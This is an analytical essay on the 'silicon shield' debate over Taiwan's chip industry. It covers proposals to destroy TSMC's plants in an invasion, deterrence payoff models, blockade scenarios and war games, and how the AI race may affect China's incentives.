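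Destroying the plants was meant to set off an economic crisis on the mainland. China's electronics industry would lose its most important supplier during a war, and the shortage would last for years afterwards. To worsen the shortage, Taiwan would announce plans to fire missiles at chip factories in China, including SMIC's in Shanghai, and the United States and South Korea would stop selling chips to Chinese buyers. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy TSMC's plants once someone had confirmed an invasion. They did not say who would confirm it or by what criteria.

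The package also included reassurances. McKinney and Harris thought waiting was becoming worse for Beijing as the Taiwanese lost interest in unification and Washington moved closer to Taipei. They wanted the United States to say clearly that it did not plan to support an independent Taiwanese state. It might also reduce its forces near China, but only once the punishments were in place, since Beijing might otherwise see an opportunity. The reassurances would lower B, Beijing's expected gain from attacking, by making the alternative better, while most of the punishments would lower it by making an attack worse.

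Cliff objected that these reassurances were already American policy and would change nothing. That is true of the formal policy, but McKinney and Harris also worried about symbolic gestures, such as Trump's phone call with Taiwan's president after the 2016 election. They think such gestures anger Beijing without helping Taiwan defend itself, and Washington could make fewer of them.

McKinney and Harris stated plainly that no single punishment would be enough to deter an invasion, but they thought the combined threats might be. Later writers have often treated the article as a claim that China would call off an invasion just to save TSMC, which is much harder to defend.

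#### Evacuating the engineers

McKinney and Harris wanted the United States and its allies to offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and to plan with Taipei to evacuate them quickly. McKinney told an interviewer in December 2021 that Taiwan could eventually rebuild its factories but would need people who knew how to run them.

Transport is not the main difficulty if the evacuation begins early. Suppose that 5 percent of TSMC's 80,000 employees are very hard to replace and that each brings two relatives. About 12,000 people would have to leave, enough to fill 40 airliners with 300 seats each. Airlines could fly them out within a few days in peacetime, but probably not after fighting had closed the airports.

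Yadav and Reason, who examined Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, are more worried about whether the organisers could identify the right people and whether those people would come back. They consider an evacuation unlikely. It would also be hard to time. If the engineers left before an attack, everyone else in Taiwan would see that the government expected to lose. The United States would also have the staff to run new plants at home, which would give it one less reason to defend Taiwan's.

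Evacuation is more credible than demolition, however, because many engineers would want to leave and other countries would gladly take them. It would also preserve expertise that Taiwan could use later. But China could still recruit the engineers who stayed. In *Deterrence Gap*, a book-length study for the Army War College, McKinney and Harris (2024) cited an estimate that a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to China.

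### Who would destroy the plants

In their original article, McKinney and Harris called on both "the United States and Taiwan" to plan for scorched earth, which left some doubt about who would act. But they described a demolition that Taipei would carry out, and they wanted Washington to avoid anything that Beijing might consider an act of war. Harris was explicit in 2023, writing in 19FortyFive's *How Taiwan Can Help to Deter a Chinese Invasion* that the United States should not threaten to bomb the plants, because that would be an attack on a friend and tantamount to declaring war on China.

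Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser until 2021, told an audience at the Nixon Foundation in November 2022 that he didn't think the United States would ever let China take the factories intact. Capturing them would give China a stronger monopoly over chips than the oil exporters' group OPEC has over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. The following March he said that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands", as Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) reported.

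Eleven days later, O'Brien told reporters in Taipei that only China threatened Taiwan and that the chip industry would not survive a war. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) said he was distancing himself from his earlier remarks. He did not clearly withdraw them, though, since the plants might survive a war despite his prediction, and Washington would then have to decide what to do.

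The Taiwanese news outlet 愛傳媒 reported in *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026) that Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, had also said several times that the United States should disable or destroy TSMC if China invaded. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, mentioned the idea at a conference in California as something other people had suggested. He didn't endorse it, but many Taiwanese were furious.

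These proposals differ in purpose from the one McKinney and Harris made in *Broken Nest*, which was meant to prevent an invasion by announcing the consequences in advance. O'Brien was mainly talking about what Washington should do after China had won. A secret American plan could serve that purpose, but it could not deter an invasion because China would not know about it.

Taipei rejected both versions. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that the government had no plans to disable the plants in a war. He said China might capture the golden hen, but it would lay no golden eggs. After Moulton's remark, the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States destroy its chip industry even if China attacked. Harris understood him to mean that Taiwanese forces would retaliate.

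According to 愛傳媒, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told the American programme *60 Minutes* that a war would destroy the company along with everything else. He was predicting the effects of fighting, not supporting deliberate demolition. If he is right, though, Taipei would be threatening to destroy plants that the war might destroy anyway.

### Whether Beijing would believe Taipei

In a simple version of the problem, China first chooses whether to invade. If it does, Taiwan chooses whether to destroy the plants. The numbers below are invented and show how much better or worse off each government would be than if there were no invasion.

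| Outcome | Taipei | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| No invasion | 0 | 0 |
| Invasion, and Taipei keeps the plants | −60 | 30 |
| Invasion, and Taipei destroys the plants | −80 | −20 |

Once China has invaded, Taipei's payoff is −60 if it keeps the plants and −80 if it destroys them, so it keeps them. Beijing can work this out beforehand, so it ignores the threat and invades, expecting to gain 30. If Taipei could irrevocably commit to destroying the plants, Beijing would expect to lose 20 by invading, so it would not. Taipei would then get 0 instead of −60.

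The threat can deter Beijing even if Beijing isn't certain that Taipei would carry it out. If an invasion would gain Beijing 30 with the plants intact and lose it 20 with them destroyed, its expected gain is zero when it puts the chance of destruction at 60 percent. Any higher chance is enough to deter it. McKinney and Harris, replying to Taiwanese critics in Taiwan News, drew a stricter lesson from *The Three-Body Problem*, that the threatened harm must "almost certainly" follow. They would be right if destruction mattered less to Beijing. If it reduced Beijing's gain by only 35 instead of 50, Beijing would have to think destruction about 86 percent likely. If it reduced the gain by less than 30, even certainty would not be enough to deter Beijing.

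The values assigned to Taipei could also be wrong, since nobody can tell how a government would feel in the last days of a losing war. Its leaders might hate TSMC making chips for the PLA, or expect the occupiers to take all the profits. Either would reduce the value of keeping the plants, and if it fell below −80, Taipei would want to destroy them.

McKinney and Harris also suggested that Taiwan's leaders publicly announce their intention to destroy the plants. Leaders often lose political support when they break a public promise. If breaking this one reduced the leaders' payoff by 25, keeping the plants would be worth −85 to them and they would prefer to carry out the threat. This would require voters to punish them for breaking it, but most Taiwanese dislike the idea of destroying the plants so much that they might be grateful instead. After a successful conquest, there would probably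 also be no free election in which voters could punish them.

A less drastic threat would be easier to believe. Eric Chan, an analyst with the US Air Force, suggests in the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* that Taipei could quietly slow the expansion of the company's plant in Nanjing, or delay chip shipments, when Chinese ships and aircraft harass the island. This would do Taiwan little harm, and Taiwan could stop if China did. But Chan suggests it only as a response to harassment, because he doesn't think such losses to China would prevent an invasion.

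#### The automatic trigger

An automatic trigger would solve the problem by taking the second decision away from Taipei, but it could also destroy the plants by mistake. If the chance of a false trigger were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 9.5 percent.

Whether a trigger is worth the risk of an accident depends on how likely an invasion is. Suppose Taiwan would be worse off by 40 if it lost the plants in peacetime. This is more than the 20 it would lose by destroying them during an invasion, because in peacetime it would otherwise have kept all their earnings. The expected loss from an accident over the 20 years is then 3.8. Taiwan would still lose 60 in an invasion without a trigger and 80 in an invasion with one.

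| Chance of invasion over 20 years without a trigger | Expected loss without a trigger | How far the trigger must reduce the chance to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | Cannot break even |
| 20% | 12 | To about 10% |
| 75% | 45 | To about 52% |

In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris put the chance of an invasion within ten years near the upper end of a 51 to 80 percent range, which would place them close to the bottom row. They noted that only 10 percent of specialists in a recent survey thought an invasion likely in that time. Someone who agreed with most of the specialists would have much less reason to accept the risk of an accident. Someone in the top row would be worse off installing the trigger even if it prevented every invasion.

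A trigger could also go off in a war that Taiwan was going to win. In most runs of the CSIS war game published in 2023, the Chinese invasion failed, but a device set off by the first landings would still have destroyed Taiwan's main industry. Waiting until defeat was certain would avoid this, but by then China might control the plants or have cut their links to the government. Beijing could also attack in ways that didn't set off the trigger, such as seizing a small outlying island, or stage a false alarm to try to set it off.

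McKinney accepted in 2024 that accidents were a problem and preferred the reported ability to shut down ASML's machines remotely. He also thought a threat would be more believable if it involved the Dutch government and ASML. They would also lose from a shutdown, but would not be ending their own country's most important industry.

### Sweden's mines and France's fleet

McKinney and Harris pointed to Sweden as a precedent. Germany depended heavily on Swedish iron ore in the Second World War. Sweden let it be known that it would wreck the mines if the Germans invaded, and they never did.

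It is hard to know how much the threat contributed to this. Sweden sold Germany the ore for most of the war and let German soldiers cross its territory by train, so Germany was getting most of what it wanted without an invasion. McKinney and Harris rely on an article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish diplomat who had negotiated wartime trade agreements and had some reason to emphasise his country's resolve. The ore was also one reason Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, because much of it was shipped in winter through the Norwegian port of Narvik.

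In The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau object that Germany wanted Sweden mainly for its ore, whereas China also has ideological and historical reasons for wanting Taiwan. Suppose ore made up 80% of what Germany hoped to gain, and TSMC 10% of what China hoped to gain. Destroying the mines would then remove most of Germany's motive, while destroying TSMC would leave 90% of China's. But this objection covers only what the invader would gain, and the threat to destroy TSMC was also meant to increase what China would lose, by cutting off chips it was already buying.

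Sweden's threat was probably easier to believe as well. Miners can reopen a flooded or collapsed mine and the ore will still be there. Taiwan would give up equipment worth many billions of dollars, and its customers might never return.

O'Brien chose a different precedent, Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. When its ally France surrendered to Germany that June, Britain feared that the Germans would take over the French ships. On 3 July, after the French admiral rejected an ultimatum, British warships attacked French ships at the Algerian port of Mers-el-Kébir and killed nearly 1,300 French sailors. Asia Business Daily's *Former White House National Security Advisor* calls the wider action Operation Catapult.

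Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir shows that a government can be ruthless enough to destroy a friend's property to keep it from an enemy. In response, the French government in Vichy broke off relations with Britain, and French aircraft bombed Gibraltar. If American missiles hit TSMC's plants, they might kill Taiwanese workers and turn people who were still resisting the occupation against the United States.

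The French navy's later sinking of its own fleet is more useful for judging a threat by Taiwan. France's naval commander, Admiral Darlan, had promised Britain that the Germans would never get the fleet, but the British had not trusted him. When German troops reached the main French naval base at Toulon in November 1942, the crews kept his promise and sank their ships. A defeated country may therefore do itself serious harm that outsiders expected it to avoid. But the sailors were carrying out prepared orders, and the ships had little value except in war, whereas TSMC's employees would be destroying a private company on which a large part of the economy depends.

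### How much the threat would add

David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming society, and that a plan to destroy the fabs would add nothing to deterrence. McKinney replied that Beijing has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has never invaded, because an invasion would have done China too much harm. Losing Taiwan's chip industry would now add to that harm. Beijing can therefore want the island for old political reasons and still be more reluctant to attack if an invasion would destroy its supply of chips.

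Chan's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the size of the threatened loss. He argues that losing the chip industry would be minor beside everything else China would lose in a war, and that Xi would accept heavy economic losses as long as the Communist Party's survival was not in doubt. Cliff largely agreed, pointing out in 2022 that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth over $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and would probably stop in a war. He still thought that adding to what China would lose by attacking could only help.

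Cliff also questioned whether anyone outside China could make this kind of calculation. Countries are not single people with consistent preferences, and he thought the value of unification to Beijing was almost entirely symbolic. Like Glaser, he expected China's leaders to accept almost any loss if they seemed about to lose Taiwan for good, because they might otherwise lose power.

Harris rejected the claim that Beijing has already "priced in" the loss, because a leader willing to accept heavy losses for Taiwan might still not accept unlimited ones. But the threat matters only to the extent that it adds to what Beijing would lose anyway.

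That extra loss depends on how likely the plants would be to keep running if no one deliberately destroyed them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that working plants would be worth 100 units to Beijing and that losing Taiwan's chips would cost it 50. After a long and destructive invasion, the plants might have a 5 percent chance of running. Destroying them would then remove an expected gain of 5 and add an expected loss of 2.5, for a total of 7.5. After a quick surrender, the chance might be 50 percent, and the total would be 75.

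The threat would therefore deter Beijing most when it expected Taiwan to give in quickly, which is also when Taipei would be least likely to carry it out. A government that surrendered to save lives and property would hardly want to destroy its most valuable property, and Beijing could demand the plants intact as a condition of peace. An automatic trigger designed for an invasion might not go off if China used a blockade to force a surrender.

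McKinney and Harris have changed their account of the purpose of threatening to destroy the plants. In Taiwan News they denied ever suggesting that China wanted the island for its semiconductors, and presented China's dependence on them as leverage. By 2024 they thought that American export controls were removing this leverage, because China had less access left to lose, and might tempt China to seize what it could no longer buy. In *Deterrence Gap* they call the result a "Silicon Magnet" and recommend destruction mainly to remove the temptation. They treat it as a stopgap while Taiwan and the United States prepare stronger deterrents.

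This makes the proposal depend more on Beijing expecting to run captured plants. McKinney argues that Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough way to run them, even without foreign suppliers. He and Harris, like Collins and Erickson, doubt that other countries would keep refusing to supply the plants. Harris pointed out that countries were still buying Russian oil and gas 15 months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

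### Morale, propaganda and harm to allies

Sacks thinks that talk of destroying Taiwan to save it would make its people less willing to fight. Yadav and Reason can imagine the destruction of the plants becoming a symbol of defiance, but they think it could also badly damage morale. If American advisers recommended it, Taiwanese people might conclude that little other help was coming.

Harris and McKinney replied in Taiwan News that some of their critics wanted the United States to fight an all-out war with China over the island, which would do far more damage than demolishing some factories. The comparison is fair about physical damage but doesn't resolve the objection about morale, because people may accept terrible losses in a war they hope to win and still resent a plan that assumes they will lose.

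Mendis and Yau also argue that a country normally deters an enemy by threatening the enemy's property, not its own. They think destroying TSMC would deprive Taiwan's forces of chips for missiles. This is probably a small problem in a short war, because the missiles would use chips already in stock. It would be more serious in a long war. They also raise a legal difficulty, since the Shanghai factories that Taiwan would threaten to bomb are civilian.

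Beijing easily turned the debate into propaganda. In February 2023, according to Sacks, Chinese state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and Foreign Minister Qin Gang used the phrase the next month. Three days after O'Brien's interview, Global Times' *US ‘chip war’ puts Taiwan’s semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023) cited both his remarks and the *Parameters* article. Tsai Ing-wen then gave O'Brien an award, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused her party of selling Taiwan out. China's Taiwan Affairs Office had already published a rebuttal of the *Parameters* article.

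McKinney blames a disinformation campaign, which he says almost always left out that the destruction would follow a Chinese invasion. That omission is misleading. But O'Brien did say that the United States would not let China have the factories, and Chinese propagandists could quote him. A threat to destroy the plants has to be public to deter anyone, and any public threat would give propagandists similar material.

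Other countries would also suffer. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official on the panel with Moulton, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year and halt manufacturing. Harris replied that a war between the United States and China would cost far more, and that the plants would be in danger only if China had already attacked. Raymond Greene, the head of the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, has since said that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026).

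Most of the plants would probably stop during a war anyway, so the additional harm from destroying them might come after the first year. If they had a 40 percent chance of restarting after one year, and replacing them elsewhere would take four, destroying them would deprive the world of an average of 1.2 more years of their production. Collins and Erickson worry about China gaining control of TSMC, but they still oppose demolition because it would make the worst outcome irreversible. McKinney argues that the loss should be irreversible, because one that China could repair would deter it less. He is right about deterrence, but if it failed, everyone else would suffer the same irreversible loss.

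McKinney said in a 2021 interview that the costs would fall mainly on China, but Bloomberg Economics' estimates for a blockade put most of the losses outside China. South Korea and Japan, whose support the package requires, would be among the worst affected, so Taiwan might find it hard to get their help.

Demolition might also make American intervention less likely. Yadav and Reason point out that the United States would have less material reason to launch a counter-offensive if the industry were destroyed. McKinney and Harris might accept this, since they were trying to reduce Taiwan's dependence on American forces. But a Taiwanese government that still hoped for American help would have a strong reason to keep the plants intact.

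### Government policy since 2021

No government had publicly adopted a plan to destroy TSMC's plants as of early December 2026. McKinney wrote in 2024 that Taiwan and the Netherlands appeared to have adopted a modified version of the idea. His evidence was the reported remote shutdown and the Taiwanese technology minister's comment about connected machines, neither of which is a declared policy. A shutdown might also be reversible, unlike the destruction he and Harris originally proposed.

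Taipei has publicly maintained that demolition is unnecessary. The economics ministry and Taiwanese experts have argued that the plants would soon stop in a war anyway, according to 愛傳媒. Washington has not endorsed what O'Brien and Colby said. Either government could have a secret demolition plan. It might keep the plants out of Chinese hands, but it could deter an invasion only if Beijing knew or suspected that it existed.

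## Whether a blockade would give Beijing leverage over chip buyers

A blockade would leave Taiwan's fabs standing but let China decide whether they got fuel and whether their chips reached customers. Foreign governments and companies that wanted chip supplies to resume might then press Taipei to give in, so their dependence on Taiwan would help China. But they could also press Beijing to lift the blockade.

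Suppose that a concession from Taipei would be worth 60 units to Beijing, that a five-week blockade would do Beijing 15 units of harm, and that Taipei would have a 40 percent chance of conceding if no outsider got involved. Beijing could expect a net gain of 9 units. If chip buyers pressed Taipei to concede and raised the chance to 60 percent, the expected gain would rise to 21. If they backed Taiwan and the chance fell to 20 percent, Beijing would expect to lose 3 units and would do better not to start the blockade.

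### From inspections to idle fabs

An armed naval blockade is an act of war, according to the Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* (2026). China would probably call it something milder, such as a quarantine or customs inspection, and present it as a domestic matter. Its coast guard could order every ship bound for Taiwan to stop first at a Chinese port, and seize those that refused. Most of the 87 American and Taiwanese specialists CSIS surveyed in 2024 thought a blockade was likely if Beijing tried to force unification within five years.

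*Lights Out?* (Cancian et al., 2025), a CSIS study of a blockade, concludes that commercial shipping would stop almost at once. All the shipping experts interviewed for the study expected the big lines to obey Chinese notices. Most charters also contain a clause that ends insurance cover if fighting breaks out between permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and the United States. Insurers sometimes cover ships in war zones, but they charge three or four times the expected losses. If 1 percent of ships were lost, insuring a $250 million gas tanker for a single trip would cost $7.5 million to $10 million. At a 10 percent loss rate and the same markup, the premium would be $75 million to $100 million, which could easily exceed the value of the gas. Governments would have to insure or operate the ships themselves.

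Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy. In 2025, Cancian and colleagues used the latest public figures to put its reserves at 12 days of natural gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. Gas is the weak point because it now generates about half of Taiwan's electricity and needs special tanks and tankers. The minimum gas reserve is due to rise to 14 days in 2027, which would help only a little. An article in The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, argues for much larger gas storage to give Taiwan more time to find outside help.

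Cancian and colleagues modelled what would happen if nothing at all reached the island:

| Week | Fuel that has run out | Electricity, compared with normal | Chip plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Near normal | Running |
| 3 | Gas | 73% | Running, while most other factories halve output |
| 9 | Coal | 24% | Nearly all stopped |
| 21 | Gas, coal and oil | 17% | Stopped |

These dates are probably optimistic, because the model includes a nuclear plant that closed in May 2025 and supplied about 6 percent of generating capacity. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas, electricity fell to 18 percent of demand by week 8. On the other hand, two extra weeks of fuel and a rationing plan kept chip production at half its normal level in week 12.

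The fabs last so long in the model because they get electricity ahead of other industries. TSMC alone used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and S&P Global has forecast that its share will reach nearly 24 percent by 2030. If all the fabs together normally used 10 percent and total supply fell to 24 percent of normal, running them at full power would take more than 40 percent of the remaining electricity. Taipei would have to take that electricity from homes and hospitals. The model therefore cuts power to chip and electronics plants by 44 percent once supply falls to 40 percent of normal, and by 92 percent once it falls to 20 percent.

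Electricity matters more than cargo space because chips and most of their ingredients are light enough to fly. Production could continue without ships if planes could still take chips out and bring hazardous chemicals in, either on military aircraft or on civilian airlines with permission to carry them. If China also closed the airspace, finished chips would pile up in Taiwan even while the fabs had power. An airlift like the one that supplied West Berlin in 1948 and 1949 might keep people alive, but it would need 860 flights a day and might provide only a fifth of normal electricity, too little for the fabs.

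#### How long customers could wait

Buyers would feel the shortage later than Taiwan would. Suppose a company had eight weeks of chips in stock. If planes kept flying until the fabs stopped in week 9, the company would run short nearly four months after the blockade began. If China closed the airspace on the first day, the company would run short after about two months.

Chip buyers' stocks vary widely. A US Commerce Department survey found that the median buyer's supply of important chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Nvidia held $19.8 billion of inventory at the end of October 2025, enough for about four months at that quarter's rate of sales, although this included unfinished chips, some of which would have been in Taiwan. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), an academic chapter on Taiwan's chip industry, cites estimates that a major disruption could raise American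 prices for logic chips by more than 50 percent. Prices would probably jump well before stocks ran out, because companies would rush to buy what remained.

The damage would also outlast the blockade if the fabs had stopped. Customers would wait at least three months for chips from new wafers, plus the time needed to restart the machines. A blockade that ended in its fourth week, with the fabs still running, might cause only a delay. Beijing could therefore frighten buyers for a few weeks without doing much lasting damage, but after about two months it could no longer restore their supplies quickly in return for a concession.

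### What the war games tested

In April 2021, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about pressure on Taiwan's chip industry, though it did not simulate a blockade. In CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), the game starts in January 2025 with a political crisis over American support for Taiwan. Three TSMC plants then stop for two months because of corrupted code, and nobody can tell whether a software failure or a cyberattack is to blame.

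Thirty people from government, industry and civil society joined American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams in an online exercise with four turns, each representing a year. In each turn, a team chose diplomatic, economic, military or other actions, named their targets and explained what it hoped to achieve. Staff at the think tank CNAS decided what happened, using a simple model that tracked public opinion, technology, company finances, chip output and demand. They gave joint actions a better chance of success and added random events. One of CNAS's findings was that Taiwan sought to remain dominant in the industry.

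The game showed that China might interrupt chip supplies without sending ships, and that uncertainty about the cause could make a response hard to organise. But CNAS ran it only once, with one set of players, and acknowledged that the result was only one possible future. A two-month stoppage with the power still on is also much easier to recover from than a blockade that uses up Taiwan's fuel. The only teams were American, Chinese and Taiwanese, so no separate players could decide whether Japan, South Korea or Europe would press Taipei to concede.

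CSIS's 26 blockade games, set in 2028, have far more detail about ships and electricity. Project staff played 21 of them, holding each side to a fixed level of force and simulating 20 weeks, one week at a time. Models calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through and how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy. The examples below use the project's standard assumptions.

| China's action | Response | Result |
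|---|---|---|
| Boards ships without firing | Taiwan keeps its forces in nearby waters | 13% of merchant ships get through |
| Boards ships without firing | Taiwan's navy and air force attack the boarders | China loses hundreds of vessels, and seizures end by week 3 |
| Uses submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | Electricity falls to a third of demand by week 10 |
| Uses submarines and mines | The United States fights inside the blockade zone | Electricity meets demand from week 7 |

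Taiwan could break a coast guard blockade alone if it was willing to fire first, but it needed American forces once China's navy joined in. Giving Taiwan weapons and intelligence without sending forces, as Washington has done for Ukraine, made little difference.

The players in the other five games were outside experts who could escalate as they liked. They included retired generals and admirals, former defence officials and people from the Japanese and Taiwanese foreign policy communities, but nobody from China. Teams for China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States played three to five weeks of the crisis in a day. Two of the five games ended in a general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are far too few to estimate the probability of war. Even if they were random samples of real crises, which they aren't, two wars in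 five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

The games also could not test whether buyers would make Taiwan give in, because the organisers assumed that Taiwan would resist and told its team and those of its partners to preserve the political status quo. The games left out sanctions, a counter-blockade of China, nuclear weapons and damage to the world economy. Even so, one aim of the organisers' recommendations was to discourage other countries from trying to restore normal trade by pressing Taiwan to submit.

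The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, ran a tabletop exercise on a slower form of coercion. In the resulting 2025 report, Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery expected China to use inspections, cyberattacks and pressure on gas suppliers such as Qatar. Taiwan could lose half its electricity within weeks and have to choose between supplying public services and supplying its chipmakers. Fox News quoted their warning that a gradual shutdown of industry would eventually turn Taiwan's problem into "a global catastrophe".

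According to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026), governments and think tanks in the United States, China and Taiwan are running war games about TSMC's chips. Official results are probably secret, so outsiders know little about how the AI boom has changed the players' decisions.

### Freymann's argument that China holds the leverage

Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the world's dependence on Taiwan works in China's favour. He told Rest of World that the supply shocks of recent years would be trivial compared with a serious disruption to Taiwan's chips (Chandran, 2026, *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*). In his book *Defending Taiwan* (2026), he argues that China might take the island in a way people don't expect (Durns, 2026, *It's Not Too Late To Save Taiwan*). He wants Washington to use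 economic resilience, careful diplomacy and military strength to deter quieter forms of coercion as well as an invasion (Hoover Institution, 2026, *Eyck Freymann On Why Taiwan Matters*).

The argument is most persuasive if China doesn't stop the chips at first. Suppose Beijing announced that all cargo to and from Taiwan must clear Chinese customs, then let AI processors through and turned back weapons. American companies would still get their chips, so an American president would have to risk a war and the chip supply to challenge customs rules. If Washington accepted the rules, however, Taiwan would gradually lose the means to defend itself, and Beijing could stop the chips whenever it liked. The United States could disable the fabs in response, but that would cause the shortage it wanted to avoid.

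In this scenario, greater dependence on Taiwan's chips makes Washington less likely to challenge the inspections at first. If Washington valued uninterrupted chip supplies at 100 and thought a challenge had a 30 percent chance of stopping those supplies, it would expect to lose 30 by acting. It should also count the risk that China cuts off the chips later, but that risk is easier to ignore because it is less immediate. If accepting the inspections created a 50 percent chance of a later cut-off, Washington would expect to lose 50 by accepting them, and the chips would be a reason to act at once.

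China's leverage depends on a threat it has not yet carried out, so other countries have time to weaken it. They could build stocks, arrange insurance and agree in advance on how to respond to inspections. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. must counter China gray-zone pressure* (2026) reports that a Stanford scholar at a symposium in Taipei in September 2026 urged Taiwan and the United States to prepare for a crisis caused by gray-zone pressure, meaning hostile acts short of open combat. These preparations would be most useful if Beijing knew about them before it started inspecting ships.

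### The cost to China's own factories

China took 53.8 percent of Taiwan's chip exports in 2023, down from 61.2 percent in 2020, according to *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, published by the Swedish research institute ISDP. A blockade that stopped Taiwan's chip exports would idle Chinese electronics factories as well as foreign ones.

Beijing could try to exempt its own trade with Taiwan from a blockade. Cancian and colleagues originally planned to assume that all trade between Taiwan and the mainland would stop, but several trade experts told them that China might continue it to protect its own economy. Continuing this trade would also increase Beijing's power over Taiwan, which gets 37 percent of its non-energy imports from the mainland. Losing those imports would cut Taiwanese manufacturing by about a fifth.

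An exemption for trade wouldn't protect Chinese customers from a power shortage, because fabs without electricity couldn't make chips for anyone. Beijing could let in some fuel to keep them going, but Taipei would decide who got the electricity. If Taipei followed the priorities in CSIS's model, it would eventually cut power to the fabs to keep homes supplied. It could also cut the fabs off earlier to push foreign governments to act, or refuse to sell to China while the blockade lasted. Either would be risky for Taipei, because it would lose export income and friendly governments might blame it for the chip shortage.

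The mildest kind of quarantine avoids most of this problem by letting fuel in and chips out, but it puts less immediate pressure on Taipei. To coerce Taiwan quickly, Beijing would have to cause shortages that hurt China's own factories. If it avoided those shortages, it would have to wait, which would give Taiwan and its partners time to look for a way around the inspections.

Escalation could easily hurt China more than losing the chips would. If Beijing would lose 200 units in a war with the United States, a 10 percent chance of war would add an expected loss of 20. That would remove almost all of the 21 units Beijing gained in the opening example, even with foreign buyers pressing Taipei to concede.

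### Whether shortages would divide or unite the buyers

A small dispute in 2025 shows how the pressure could work. That September, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from the plant in Dongguan where Nexperia packages most of its chips. These are cheap, basic parts, but carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and Honda cut output in North America. In November, China began allowing exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

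China got much of what it wanted in about seven weeks by withholding chips worth a tiny fraction of TSMC's. But the Dutch gave up no independence by suspending an order affecting one company. Beijing would be asking Taipei to give up some of its self-government, so Taipei would presumably resist harder. The chips also came from a factory in China, so no foreign navy could have stopped China from withholding them.

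The 1973 oil crisis divided oil buyers at first and later brought them together. When Arab producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because of its support for Israel, Japan and the European Community issued statements more sympathetic to the Arab position within weeks. The following year, the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. If chip buyers behaved the same way, Beijing's best chance of a concession would come in the first weeks, before they organised.

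The Soviet blockade of West Berlin backfired. The airlift turned it into a diplomatic disaster for Moscow and contributed to the founding of NATO. But Berlin made almost nothing that the rest of the world urgently needed, so allied governments could wait while its economy stood still. An airlift to Taiwan would not keep the fabs running, so chip buyers would lose patience as their stocks ran out.

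Chip buyers also depend on China for markets and materials, which makes them less likely to confront it, but they have some leverage too. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), from the Italian think tank IAI, points to ASML's monopoly on EUV machines as a possible source of European influence. European governments could threaten to stop ASML from servicing the older machines in Chinese fabs if China kept Taiwan's chips from reaching Europe. The threat would be stronger if Japan and the United States joined.

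## Whether the AI race gives China a reason to cut off American chips

A chip shortage that hurt American companies would ordinarily do Beijing no good. But if China's leaders thought the AI race would decide which country dominates the rest of the century, they might count American losses as Chinese gains.

Suppose that if Taiwan's chip production stopped, China would lose 50 units and the United States 80, and let w be the value Beijing puts on each unit of American loss. The deterrent effect of the chips is then 50 − 80w. It is 50 if w is zero, 30 if w is 0.25, and zero if w is 0.625. Above 0.625, the chips give Beijing a reason to attack. If Beijing expected to gain 40 from an attack, before counting the effect on chips, it would hold back if w were zero but attack if w were 0.25. By raising w, the AI race could therefore weaken the silicon shield well before it made the chips a reason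 to attack.

### The argument and what it requires

Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Lawfare, 2025) that American AI developers have a narrow lead largely because they can buy better chips. TSMC makes nearly all of those chips in Taiwan, and export controls keep most of them out of China. Stopping production would therefore hurt the United States more than China, and China could benefit without capturing any working fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most in any decision to attack, but they think AI could add to the political motive if Chinese leaders came to believe they were falling irrevocably behind.

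Technology analyst Ben Thompson made a similar argument about timing in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025). China's military and industrial position improves every year, so Beijing has been sensible to wait. But if the United States were developing AI with real military value while China was cut off from the necessary chips, it might be safer for Beijing to move sooner. Thompson would reduce the danger by letting China buy the chips.

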